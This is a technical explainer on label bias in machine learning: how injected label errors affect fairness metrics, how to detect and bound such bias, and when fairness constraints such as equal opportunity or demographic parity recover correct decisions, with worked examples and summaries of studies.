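In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of group size and of errors in the validation labels. They trained neural networks to decide whether breast tissue in a mammogram was dense, using about 192,000 images. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer: Hologic (89.0%), GE (8.3%) and Fujifilm (2.7%). A model could identify the manufacturer perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a model could identify no better than chance.

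Radiologists grade density from A to D, and the researchers counted C and D as dense. In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients with grade C. They left grade D alone because they thought mistakes between B and C were more realistic. This flipped the labels of about 27% or 28% of a manufacturer's dense images.

The researchers set one cut-off for everyone, so that 10% of the non-dense validation images were classified as dense. They did this once with clean validation labels and once with labels that had the same kind of errors as the training data. The table shows the true positive rates on clean test labels.

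| Group with wrong labels | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Fujifilm | Clean | 75.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Fujifilm | Biased | 72.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| GE | Clean | 94.1% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
| GE | Biased | 93.1% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Hologic | Clean | 93.8% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Hologic | Biased | 84.4% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

When a small group had the wrong labels, its true positive rate fell by 13 to 20 points, and clean validation labels did little to help. The large Hologic group mostly determines the shared cut-off, which is then too high for the mislabelled group because the model gives that group lower scores.

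When Hologic's own images had the wrong labels, clean validation data almost removed the harm, because the cut-off fell along with Hologic's scores. With biased validation labels, Hologic's rate dropped to 51.8%. Many dense images in the validation set were labelled non-dense, so they looked like false positives when the model correctly gave them high scores. Keeping the apparent false positive rate at 10% required a much higher cut-off, which also hurt the other two groups.

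The results for the random groups confirm that a bad cut-off can cause most of the harm. When one of the three groups had wrong labels, all three had true positive rates of about 91% with clean validation labels and about 83% with biased ones. An injection test that corrupts only the training labels would not have revealed this drop.

Stanley and colleagues assumed that the original density grades were correct. They tested only one error rate. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Scanner manufacturers are also easier to identify than some demographic groups.

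### Finding the labels that matter

Researchers can also inject label bias to test a method for finding wrong labels, because they know which labels they changed. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes such a test with handwritten digits and chest X-rays. After flipping labels, the researchers estimated how much each training example contributed to the model's mistakes on test data. Examples with a large average contribution are candidates for checking.

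An applicant cannot learn from a group's average results whether biased labels changed their own outcome. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) examines individual predictions, using a targeted search instead of random label flips. It ranks training labels by their estimated effect on one person's prediction and looks for an alternative set of labels that would change that prediction. If it finds one, the decision depends on the labels that were changed, though the original labels may still be correct.

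### Injected bias in language models

Developers often tune language models with preference labels, which record the answer a judge preferred among several. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Bias in the labels can therefore pass to the reward model and then to the language model.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open-weight language models: GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. The models had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied only names and pronouns. When a preference label went against the gender stereotype, they flipped it with a set probability. If the job held mostly by men is the favourable answer, these flips create symmetric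 label bias, because men gain positive labels and women lose them at the same rate.

With standard neural reward models, GPT-OSS gave substantially more stereotypical job recommendations as the flip rate rose. Names and pronouns revealed the person's gender, so the symmetric flips did not cancel out as they would have without such proxies. The model's film recommendations also became more stereotypical, although the researchers had tuned it only on job recommendations. Testing only job recommendations would have missed this effect.

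The researchers also tried reward models that received only scores on written criteria. One criterion measured whether an answer changed with a person's demographic details, but not which gender benefited. With these reward models, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little as the flip rate rose. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results. In all these tests, the language models learned from the best-scoring answers in a fixed set, so the results may not apply to training in which a model keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score.

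## Measuring unfairness when the true labels are unknown

An injection test starts from labels the analyst trusts, but most organisations have only the observed labels. They therefore test a classifier on data with the same kinds of errors as its training data. Such a test can still give the right value for some fairness measures, and which ones depends on the noise model.

### Measured and real error rates

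An auditor measures a group's true positive rate (TPR) as the share of people with positive observed labels whom the classifier accepts. Some of those people may be unqualified. Let m be the share of the group's positive labels that are wrong. If errors depend only on group and true label, the classifier accepts the unqualified people with positive labels at its real false positive rate (FPR), so

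measured TPR = (1 − m) × real TPR + m × real FPR.

In the same way, if k is the share of the group's negative labels that are wrong,

measured FPR = (1 − k) × real FPR + k × real TPR.

One-sided flipping gives B no undeserved positive labels, so m is zero. B's measured true positive rate is correct because the people who keep their positive labels are a random sample of B's qualified members. But some of B's negative labels belong to qualified people, so k is above zero and the measured false positive rate is wrong.

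Under symmetric label bias, A's true positive rate is wrong too. With ρ at 0.2, 92 of A's 632 positive labels belong to unqualified people. The classifier trained on these labels accepts 96.3% of A's qualified applicants and 60.9% of its unqualified ones, so

measured TPR = (540/632) × 96.3% + (92/632) × 60.9% = 91.1%.

B's true positive rate is 59.3% on either set of labels. A real gap of 37 points therefore looks like 32.

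The table compares real and measured values in the example population. A has symmetric label bias with ρ = 0.2. B has either the same flip rate or missing positives with β = 0.6, and both cases lead to the same decisions.

| Measure | A, real | A, measured | B, real | B, measured, flipped labels | B, measured, missing positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
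| True positive rate | 96.3% | 91.1% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| False positive rate | 60.9% | 60.9% | 17.4% | 25.4% | 17.4% |
| Qualified share of those accepted | 65.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 70.6% |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 73.0% |

Acceptance rates are calculated without the true labels, so flipped labels cannot distort them. Missing positives can, because the people missing from the data were more likely than average to be accepted. An auditor who checks demographic parity therefore needs the full list of applicants.

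The share of accepted applicants who are qualified is the most misleading measure here. B's accepted applicants are really more likely to be qualified than A's (80% against 65%), because they had to pass a higher cut-off. With flipped labels they appear less likely to be qualified (64% against 72%), so an auditor could conclude that the classifier is too lenient towards B. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated how far small errors in the data could change several fairness measures on 14 standard datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust, and measures that compare the share of accepted applicants who are qualified were the most fragile.

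B's measured true positive rate is reliable only if the flips are random among its qualified members. If all 108 errors fall on the 0.6 and 0.7 bands instead, the true rate is 180 of B's 540 qualified members, or 33.3%, but the measured rate is 180 of the 432 people with positive labels, or 41.7%. The measured rate is too high because the classifier rejects all the qualified people whom the labellers wrongly marked negative.

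A classifier can also satisfy equalized odds on biased labels but violate it on the true ones. Suppose the measured true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in both groups. Under symmetric bias at 20%, the real rates are 90% and 20% in A, but 80% and 6% in B. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) also concludes that equalized odds on labels with group-dependent errors can leave gaps in the real rates. Its proof assumes that, once the observed label is known, a prediction adds no information about the true label. That assumption is doubtful, because among B's applicants with negative labels in the example, 44% of those the classifier accepts are qualified, compared with 10% of those it rejects.

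Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025), in *Medicine After Death*, used two existing sets of COMPAS labels rather than injecting errors. One set is known to be highly biased, and the other is a widely accepted proxy for the outcome of interest. The biased labels led to a wrong diagnosis of the model's unfairness and then to a wrong repair. Explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, also highlighted different features depending on which labels had trained the model.

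An accurate explanation of a model can still mislead a user who does not know that the labels are biased. The user may think a feature causes the outcome when it predicts the labellers' mistakes. The better set of COMPAS labels is itself a proxy, so the study compares two imperfect measures.

### Scores calibrated to biased labels

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, studied how label bias affects group sufficiency, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. This is slightly weaker than calibration within each group, because 70% of people with a score of 0.7 need not be qualified, as long as the share is the same in both groups.

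The argument is short when there are two classes. Let a be the rate at which a group's unqualified members receive positive labels, and b the rate at which its qualified members receive negative ones. Then q = a + (1 − a − b)p, and so

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b).

A score equal to q is perfectly calibrated to the observed labels in both groups. But if a and b differ between the groups, the same q usually corresponds to a different p in each group. Under symmetric bias at 20%, half of the members of A who score 0.6 are qualified, compared with three quarters of those in B.

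This result requires that errors depend only on group and true label, and that a and b not add up to one in either group, since the labels would then contain no information. The groups can still agree at a single score, because each group's p is a straight-line function of q and two different lines cross at most once. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the lines coincide, and a score with group sufficiency on the observed labels also has it on the true ones. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi proved a general version for any number of classes.

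They also proposed a regulariser, which is an extra penalty in training. It is based on the conditional mutual information between the true label Y and the group G, given the score S:

I(Y; G | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, G).

H is the average uncertainty about the true label. The difference is zero when knowing a person's group adds nothing to what can be learned about the true label from the score, a condition called group sufficiency. The average gap between groups is provably at most √2/K times the square root of this difference, where K is the number of classes.

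Because the true labels are unknown, two small models estimate the uncertainty. One predicts the true label from the score alone, and the other from the score and the group. Both use each group's label error rates to correct for wrong labels. Training alternates between updating these models and updating the classifier. The classifier needs people's group membership only during training.

The researchers tested the penalty on eight datasets, combining it with several existing training methods. In four of the datasets, all tabular, they added errors to one group's labels. In one test on Adult, they changed 75% of women's positive labels to negative. They measured the sufficiency gap, the average difference between a group's true rate of positives and the overall rate at the same score. It was 0.029 with ordinary training, 0.016 with the penalty and 0.013 for a model trained on the true labels.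 The AUC hardly changed.

Across the four tabular datasets and two kinds of injected error, a model with this penalty had the lowest sufficiency gap in seven of eight tests. But on law-school records, the models with the lowest gaps were useless, with AUCs below 0.26, which is worse than random ranking. A small sufficiency gap should therefore be reported with an accuracy figure.

These tests also used the true error rates and a validation set with correct labels, which an organisation with only biased labels would lack. When the researchers chose settings using biased validation labels, the penalty reduced the average gap in six of the eight tests, left it unchanged in one and increased it in one. The other four datasets had errors from real labelling. On three of them, ordinary training already produced a gap below 0.01. On the fourth, which covered school grades, the gap was larger and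 the penalty reduced it, but the results varied widely between runs. The researchers warn that the penalty becomes biased if errors also depend on features.

### Relabelled samples and later outcomes

The most direct way to find label bias is to ask better-informed judges to relabel a random sample without seeing anyone's group or original label. The sample should include positives and negatives from both groups, because the errors to find include both people in group A wrongly labeled positive and people in group B wrongly labeled negative.

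When ρ_B is 0.2, 19% of the example group's negative labels are wrong. In a large dataset with the same proportions, a check of 100 negative labels would find about 19 errors, give or take about eight, which puts ρ_B between about 13% and 26%. Checking 400 would narrow the range to about 17% to 23%. Judges can find errors faster by starting with people whom the classifier accepts despite a negative label, but that sample overstates the group's overall error rate.

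Later outcomes can also reveal the true labels. An employer who trained a classifier on managers' scores can check whether members of A and B with the same classifier score later perform equally well in the job. If the labels were biased against B, its members will do better. The employer sees no outcomes for rejected applicants, but the comparison still works as long as hiring followed the score. The employer cannot calculate the true positive rate this way, because that rate also depends on the rejected applicants.

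Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in an algorithm that hospitals across the United States used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Tech for Humanity Lab's *Addressing Bias in AI Healthcare* describes the algorithm as systematically biased against Black patients.

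A later outcome is useful only if it is less biased than the original label. For example, employers may measure job performance through managers' reviews, and Fawkes and colleagues cite research showing that such reviews are often discriminatory.

### Signals in the observed labels

Some methods look for label bias without any new labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a measure called separation difference. An analyst trains a classifier on part of the dataset, scores the rest, and calculates

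SD = ½[(AUC_A − AUC_B) + (X_AB − X_BA)].

AUC_A and AUC_B are the AUCs within groups A and B. X_AB is the probability that a random positive from A scores higher than a random negative from B, and X_BA is the same probability with the groups swapped. All four use observed labels. Label bias should make B's positives and negatives harder to separate, so a high value is a warning sign.

In the example population, the separation difference is zero when the labels are correct. When ρ_B is 0.2, the AUC is 0.806 in A and 0.748 in B, X_AB is 0.863, and X_BA is 0.691, which gives a separation difference of 0.115.

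The researchers tested the measure by flipping 20%, 80% and 95% of group B's positive labels. It rose with the flip rate on every dataset except COMPAS, where the increase was barely noticeable. It stayed fairly stable when they instead removed members of B or added a proxy for group membership. They offer no threshold that separates mild from serious bias, so the measure is more useful for comparing datasets than for judging a single one.

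Separation difference can also miss label bias. If the classifier cannot distinguish the example groups, the AUC within A is still 0.058 higher than within B, but X_AB is now 0.058 lower than X_BA, so the two differences cancel. This may help explain the COMPAS result, since its features predict group only weakly. It is not the whole explanation, because the measure responded on Folktables, where the proxies for group are equally weak. A high value does not identify the noise model either. Missing positives with β at 0.6 give a separation difference of 0.107, although every remaining label is correct.

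Parikh and colleagues developed a method for image segmentation that also estimates the direction of label errors. They adapted confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. They divided the images into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no labels were checked with a model trained on them. To estimate the direction of the errors, they compared the area the labels seemed to include wrongly with the area they seemed to leave out.

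They tested this on the face images where they had shrunk some of the women's outlines. The suspected error rate for men stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no shrunken outlines to 15.0% with half of them shrunken. The method also correctly detected that the labels left out too much.

The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were too small, because the model had learned to treat small outlines as normal. The signal was also hard to interpret on real data. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any bias. This difference could come from worse labels or from images that are harder to outline.

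### How much label bias would overturn a finding

When nobody can measure the flip rate, an auditor can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large it would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues used this method to study white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. They let α be the share of all white defendants who belong to this group, then calculated the highest and lowest value each fairness measure could take across every possible distribution of the group over the risk scores. The method does not assume that errors are random.

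The corresponding flip rate, ρ_A, is larger than α because its denominator includes only white reoffenders. About 39% of white defendants in the COMPAS data had a new arrest, so if α is 0.07, ρ_A is 0.07/(0.39 + 0.07), or about 15%.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS and to a risk score they had built from Pennsylvania sentencing records:

- COMPAS appears well calibrated by race when arrest is the outcome. In a regression test, a ρ_A of about 9% could be enough to overturn that finding, depending on which scores the hidden reoffenders have. At about 15%, the finding fails however they are distributed. In another test, which compared the groups at each of ten risk levels, 20 hidden reoffenders at level eight were enough.
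- The Pennsylvania score appears to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Of the 31,607 white offenders in the test data, 13,552 had a new arrest. If another 1,001 had reoffended without one, the score could be well calibrated. That is a ρ_A of 6.9%.

Sensitivity analysis can also strengthen a finding. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Hidden reoffenders could make the true gap in wrong high-risk ratings smaller than the reported one only if fewer than 23% of them had high-risk ratings, and could do the same for the gap in wrong low-risk ratings only if more than 52% did. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so hidden reoffenders cannot explain away both gaps.

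The drawback is that the possible range is often wide. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is 0.69 when arrest is the outcome. If α is 0.12, the value at which Black and white defendants would have equal reoffending rates, the real AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues concede that the extremes are unlikely, because hidden reoffenders probably have a mixture of scores.

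Fawkes and colleagues built software that calculates such ranges for many combinations of measure and bias, and it reproduced the COMPAS results. When they added the assumption that errors do not depend on features, the ranges narrowed considerably. The share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rates as low risk then had only one possible value, for the same reason that one-sided flipping does not change B's true positive rate. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few as possible. But an analysis with few assumptions may be inconclusive. For example, with 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, a classifier trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds could still violate it by the largest possible amount.

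### Label bias or a real difference

As with the choice of noise model, an auditor cannot tell from the observed labels alone whether bias exists, even knowing the rate of positive labels in every band. With ρ_B at 0.2, the rates in B's five bands are 8%, 32%, 48%, 56% and 72%. A group with correct labels and these true probabilities would produce the same data and the same separation difference, 0.115. Rejecting the middle band is a mistake if the labels are biased but correct if they are accurate, and more data of the same kind would not help to distinguish the two cases. The researchers who proposed separation difference concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that reflect real differences between groups.

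Some methods try to break the tie by assuming that each group includes people who are certain to be qualified. If so, the highest score in a group equals one minus its flip rate. In the example, B's highest score is 0.72, so this method estimates a flip rate of 28% instead of the true 20%. It also estimates a flip rate of 10% in A, whose labels are correct, because nobody's true probability of being qualified is above 0.9. Dividing B's highest score by A's gives 0.8, which implies the correct flip rate of 20%. But this works only if the best applicants in both groups are equally likely to be qualified, and an auditor who doubts that the groups are equal cannot assume that.

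Fogliato and colleagues tried the highest-score method on COMPAS with four types of classifier. It estimated that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders had escaped arrest. A second method, which assumes that features completely determine who reoffends, estimated 54% to 55% for white reoffenders and 42% to 44% for Black reoffenders. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to false assumptions and poor models. With most of the classifiers, both methods estimated more hidden reoffending among white defendants, but their estimates differ too much to be used to correct an audit.

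Evidence about how the labels arose is more useful than another calculation on the same data. Examples include a relabelled sample, a survey of offending or a record of who received a medical test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases. The duty covers biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that the rules do not specify how providers should do this.

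The original date for most of these systems was 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

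## When a fairness constraint repairs biased labels and when it makes things worse

An organisation that cannot obtain correct labels can still impose a fairness constraint, which requires its classifier to treat the groups equally by some measure. Such a constraint normally reduces accuracy, but when labels are biased it can restore the decisions that correct labels would have produced. However, a constraint that does not match the noise model can make correct decisions wrong.

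### How constrained training works

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that disagrees with the fewest observed labels, while constrained training considers only classifiers that satisfy the constraint. One common method adds a penalty for any gap between the groups and increases it until the gap closes. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, the penalty moves their cut-offs in opposite directions. In the example population, with one-sided flipping at 20%, ordinary training produces effective cut-offs of 0.5 in A and 0.625 in B. An equal opportunity constraint raises A's cut-off and lowers B's until both are 0.556.

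The organisation measures both the errors and the gap on the biased data, because it has no other data. The aim is to recover the right rule, meaning the rule that is most accurate on correct labels. In the example population, the right rule accepts the top three bands in both groups and is correct for 1,480 of the 2,000 applicants.

Blum and Stangl describe two ways a fairness constraint can fail to recover the right rule. The right rule may violate the constraint when measured on the biased data, so training excludes it. Or the right rule may satisfy the constraint, but a worse rule that also satisfies it may fit the biased labels better, so training selects the worse rule.

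### A theorem on recovery

Blum and Stangl proved that equal opportunity can meet both requirements. Their theorem assumes that the right rule accepts the same share of each group and errs at the same rate η in both, with the errors spread evenly over everyone. The two groups therefore have the same share of qualified people. The theorem also assumes that flips and losses occur at random and only in B's records, that the classifier can tell the groups apart, and that the data are unlimited.

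Let r be B's share of the population, β the keep rate for B's positives and β_neg the keep rate for its negatives. The right rule has the fewest apparent errors of all rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β(1 − 2ρ_B) − ηβ_neg] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ(1 − 2ρ_B)] > 0.

The first inequality means that, with both groups pooled, positive labels outnumber negative ones among the people the right rule accepts. The second means that, again with both groups pooled, negative labels outnumber positive ones among the people it rejects. A's correct labels can therefore outweigh B's damaged ones, more easily when B is small. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold for every flip rate below one and every keep rate above zero.

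In Blum and Stangl's diagram of total rejection, the members of B whom the right rule accepts have only 20 positive labels left, against 30 negative ones, so ordinary training rejects them. If we add an equally large group A, with 180 people and complete records, the right rule accepts 60 qualified and 30 unqualified people from it. Equal opportunity forbids rejecting everyone in B while accepting people from A, so training has to choose one policy for both groups. Accepting the people whom the right rule accepts produces 60 apparent errors across the two groups, while rejecting them produces 80, so the constrained classifier correctly accepts them.

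The proof has four steps:

1. The right rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, because random flips and losses do not change B's measured true positive rate.
2. Any other classifier rejects some people whom the right rule accepts, or accepts some whom it rejects. If a group has both kinds of departure, undoing them together in the ratio η/(1 − η) to 1 keeps the true positive rate fixed and reduces the apparent errors. This can continue until each group has at most one kind.
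3. Equal opportunity then forces both groups to have the same kind of departure, of the same size.
4. The number of apparent errors changes in a straight line as the departure grows, so the minimum lies at an end of the line. The only candidates are the right rule, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. The two inequalities say that the right rule beats the others.

The table gives Blum and Stangl's verdicts on each remedy, including reweighting the training examples.

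| Remedy | Missing positives | One-sided flipping | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under the inequalities | Recovers, under the inequalities | Recovers, under the inequalities |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under the same inequalities | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalized odds fails under flipping because flipped labels raise the correct rule's measured false positive rate in group B. Missing positives do not raise that rate. The verdict on demographic parity under flipping is wrong, as explained below.

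Blum and Stangl also observed that their conditions are tight, because if either inequality fails, accepting everyone or rejecting everyone looks at least as accurate as the right rule. Sharma and Deshpande proved in a different way that the conditions are necessary and sufficient. In the theorem's setting, everyone's true probability is either η or 1 − η, so any cut-off between those values gives the right rule. Sharma and Deshpande showed that the constraint places both groups' cut-offs in that range exactly when the inequalities hold.

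They also relaxed the assumptions in three ways:

- The error rate may vary from person to person, up to a maximum below one half. The same inequalities, with the maximum in place of η, are then enough for recovery.
- True probabilities may take any values if the comparison is with a classifier that can decline to decide uncertain cases, for example by passing them to a person. The constrained classifier then agrees with the best such classifier on everyone whom that classifier does decide.
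- The search may cover any family of classifiers, provided that the best one stays best when the probabilities are slightly distorted. If it tolerates distortions of size ε and B's records suffer only from flips, the conditions reduce to rρ_B ≤ ε.

All three versions still require the right rule to satisfy equal opportunity on the true labels.

### Where recovery stops

In the example population, η varies between bands, up to 0.4. One-sided flipping does not change B's measured true positive rates, so equal opportunity makes the classifier accept the same top bands in both groups. The table compares the choices when A and B each have 1,000 applicants.

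| Bands accepted in both groups | Apparent errors, ρ_B = 0.2 | Apparent errors, ρ_B = 0.4 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 724 | 688 | 1,240 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 620 | 640 | 1,400 |
| 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 | 588 | 656 | 1,480 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 | 700 | 800 | 1,400 |

At a flip rate of 0.2, the correct rule has 588 apparent errors and the next best rule that satisfies the constraint has 620, so training recovers the correct rule. Without the constraint, the classifier would have rejected B's 0.6 band, which gives only 580 apparent errors. The constraint therefore adds eight apparent errors but yields 40 more correct decisions.

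At 0.4, the right rule has 656 apparent errors and the stricter rule has 640, so the constrained classifier follows the stricter rule and rejects the 0.6 band in both groups. It still does better overall than ordinary training, which makes 1,360 correct decisions. It accepts 400 members of B instead of 200, but it also wrongly rejects 200 members of A whom ordinary training would have accepted.

The shared cut-off explains both results. Because the example groups are identical, equal opportunity gives them the same cut-off that a classifier would learn if it could not tell them apart, 1/(2(1 − rρ_B)), where r is group B's share of the data and ρ_B is its flip rate. The 0.6 band passes this cut-off when rρ_B is below one sixth, so with equal-sized groups the constraint recovers the right rule only at flip rates below one third. At a flip rate of 0.4, it recovers the right rule if B makes up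 less than about 42% of the data. If B makes up less than a sixth of the data, it does so at any flip rate below one.

Repeated bias uses up this margin quickly. If labellers wrongly mark a fifth of B's remaining positives as negative in each round, equal opportunity recovers the right rule after one round but not after two, when 36% of B's positives have the wrong label.

The theorem's assumption of unlimited data also matters in practice. Akpinar and colleagues simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with missing positives, using three features per person and a logistic regression with seven adjustable weights. B was 20% of the population and η was 0.4. They imposed equalized odds, which should work here in theory, and measured how often the constrained classifier made the same decision as the right rule. The average over 50 runs and all levels of bias was 98.2% with 30,000 training examples,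 94.2% with 3,000 and 83.7% with 300.

With 3,000 examples, the ordinary classifier came closer to the right rule than the constrained one when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. An organisation with a small, mildly biased dataset could therefore do better without the constraint. Adjusting the cut-offs after training gave similar results when all the theorem's assumptions held.

### Symmetric bias and errors in A's favour

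Blum and Stangl's theorem does not cover symmetric label bias, where some of A's unqualified members also have positive labels. At a flip rate of 0.2, the right rule accepts 440 of A's 540 qualified members but only 32 of the 92 unqualified ones with positive labels. Its measured true positive rate is therefore 472/632, or 74.7%, in A but still 81.5% in B. Equal opportunity measured on these labels rules out the right rule, even though the rule satisfies it on the true labels.

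The constrained classifier still does better than an ordinary one. To equalise the measured rates exactly, it has to choose at random whom to accept within a band. The solution with the fewest apparent errors applies the right rule to B and accepts about 83 extra people from A's 0.4 band. The real true positive rates are then 87.6% in A and 81.5% in B, a gap of six points, compared with 37 without a constraint.

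Demographic parity allows the right rule because that rule accepts 600 people from each group, whatever their labels. The right rule also has the fewest apparent errors, 616, compared with 680 for the nearest alternatives, which accept one band more or fewer in both groups. When the groups are identical, parity gives them the same cut-off as a classifier that cannot tell them apart. If the groups are also equally large, that cut-off stays at one half for every flip rate below one.

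The cut-off moves when the groups differ in size. If B is 20% of the population and ρ is 0.4, the cut-off falls to 0.3. The constrained classifier then accepts the 0.4 band in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity but accepts too many people from both.

### Whether the constraint still holds on the true labels

A firm may want equal treatment even if it doesn't recover the right rule. Liao and Naghizadeh studied whether a classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint on biased labels also satisfies it on the true ones. In their model, each person has a single score, and the firm sets a separate cut-off for each group.

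Liao and Naghizadeh proved that when labellers flip some of B's qualified members to negative, demographic parity and equal opportunity continue to hold on the true labels. Equal false positive rates do not, so equalized odds may fail too. These flips leave the distribution of scores among B's recorded positives unchanged but distort it among B's recorded negatives. When labellers instead flip some of A's unqualified members to positive, the distortion is among A's recorded positives, so demographic parity and equal false positive rates continue to hold, while equal opportunity generally fails. Of these constraints, only demographic parity holds under both kinds of flip.

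A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint while its decisions get worse. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that mislabelling qualified members of B as unqualified raises the cut-offs for both groups under each of the three constraints. In the example population, the shared cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.556 at a flip rate of 0.2 and to 0.625 at 0.4. At the higher rate, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels but wrongly rejects 200 people from each group. The firm's payoff also falls, and part of the loss now comes from A. This gives the firm a reason to clean B's labels that it would not have without a constraint.

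Liao and Naghizadeh tested these results on credit scores from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, with white borrowers as group A and Black borrowers as group B. They treated the recorded repayment probabilities as true, reduced them by the same factor for all Black borrowers, and chose cut-offs using the altered data. Demographic parity and equal opportunity still held on the original data, but the gap in false positive rates grew from below 0.01 to 0.04.

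Without a constraint, the lender would have rejected every Black applicant even at fairly low levels of bias. Liao and Naghizadeh assumed that a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender requires a repayment probability of 10/11, or 90.9%. A flip rate above about 9% puts every Black applicant below that requirement. Every constraint they tested prevented this exclusion. Most of them cost the lender money as the bias grew, because they raised the cut-off for white applicants, who were 88% of the data.

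In two further experiments, Liao and Naghizadeh flipped labels in Adult, with women as group B, and in a set of German credit records, with people under 30 as group B. They trained constrained logistic regressions and measured each constraint's violation on the original labels. The table gives the slope of the violation against the level of bias. A slope of 0.5 means that ten more percentage points of bias increased the violation by about five points.

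| Constraint | Adult, B's qualified flipped | Adult, A's unqualified flipped | Adult, both | German, B's qualified flipped | German, A's unqualified flipped | German, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.015 | −0.005 | 0.027 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.572 | 0.068 | 0.007 | 0.144 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.003 | 0.350 |
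| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.556 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.315 |

Demographic parity changed little throughout, including when both groups had wrong labels. Equal opportunity failed on the Adult dataset once unqualified members of group A received positive labels, as the theory predicts. It held on the German records. Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this to the small number of unqualified people over 30 and to true positive rates already close to one. Both experiments treat the original labels as correct.

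### Why the studies disagree about demographic parity

Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate under one-sided flipping, while Liao and Naghizadeh find it robust. They disagree partly because Blum and Stangl want to recover the right rule, while Liao and Naghizadeh ask whether the groups still have equal acceptance rates.

But the goals do not explain all of it, because demographic parity can recover the right rule from flipped labels. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, half of each group is qualified, the features reveal exactly who, and half of B's positives are missing from the data. The right rule then accepts half of A's records but only a third of B's, so parity rules it out. Blum and Stangl assert a similar problem for flipped labels without giving an example. Flipping labels removes no records, so the right rule still accepts half of each group and parity allows it.

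Sharma and Deshpande derived the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the right rule. If no records are missing, their two inequalities reduce to

1 − 2η − 2rρ_B(1 − η) > 0 and 1 − 2η + 2rηρ_B > 0.

Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity reduce to the same two conditions. So under one-sided flipping with equally qualified groups, either both constraints work or neither does.

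Sharma and Deshpande also state their result for missing records, but they assume in the proof that the bias doesn't change a rule's acceptance rate. Missing positives do change it, so Blum and Stangl's counterexample still holds. In the example population with a keep rate of 60%, the right rule accepts 60% of A's records and 54.1% of B's. A complete list of applicants would avoid the problem.

### When the groups really differ

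The most doubtful assumption behind recovery is that the groups are equally qualified. If they are not, the right rule usually has different true positive rates in the two groups, and equal opportunity rules it out even when every label is correct. Akpinar and colleagues show this with a formula. If the right rule accepts a share s of a group and errs at rate η, its true positive rate is

(1 − η)s/((1 − η)s + η(1 − s)).

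With η at 0.4, this is 60% when s is 0.5 and 86% when s is 0.8. In their simulation of those two groups, 40% of B's positives were missing. The classifier trained under equalized odds agreed with the right rule on only 42.3% of decisions about B, the smaller group, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

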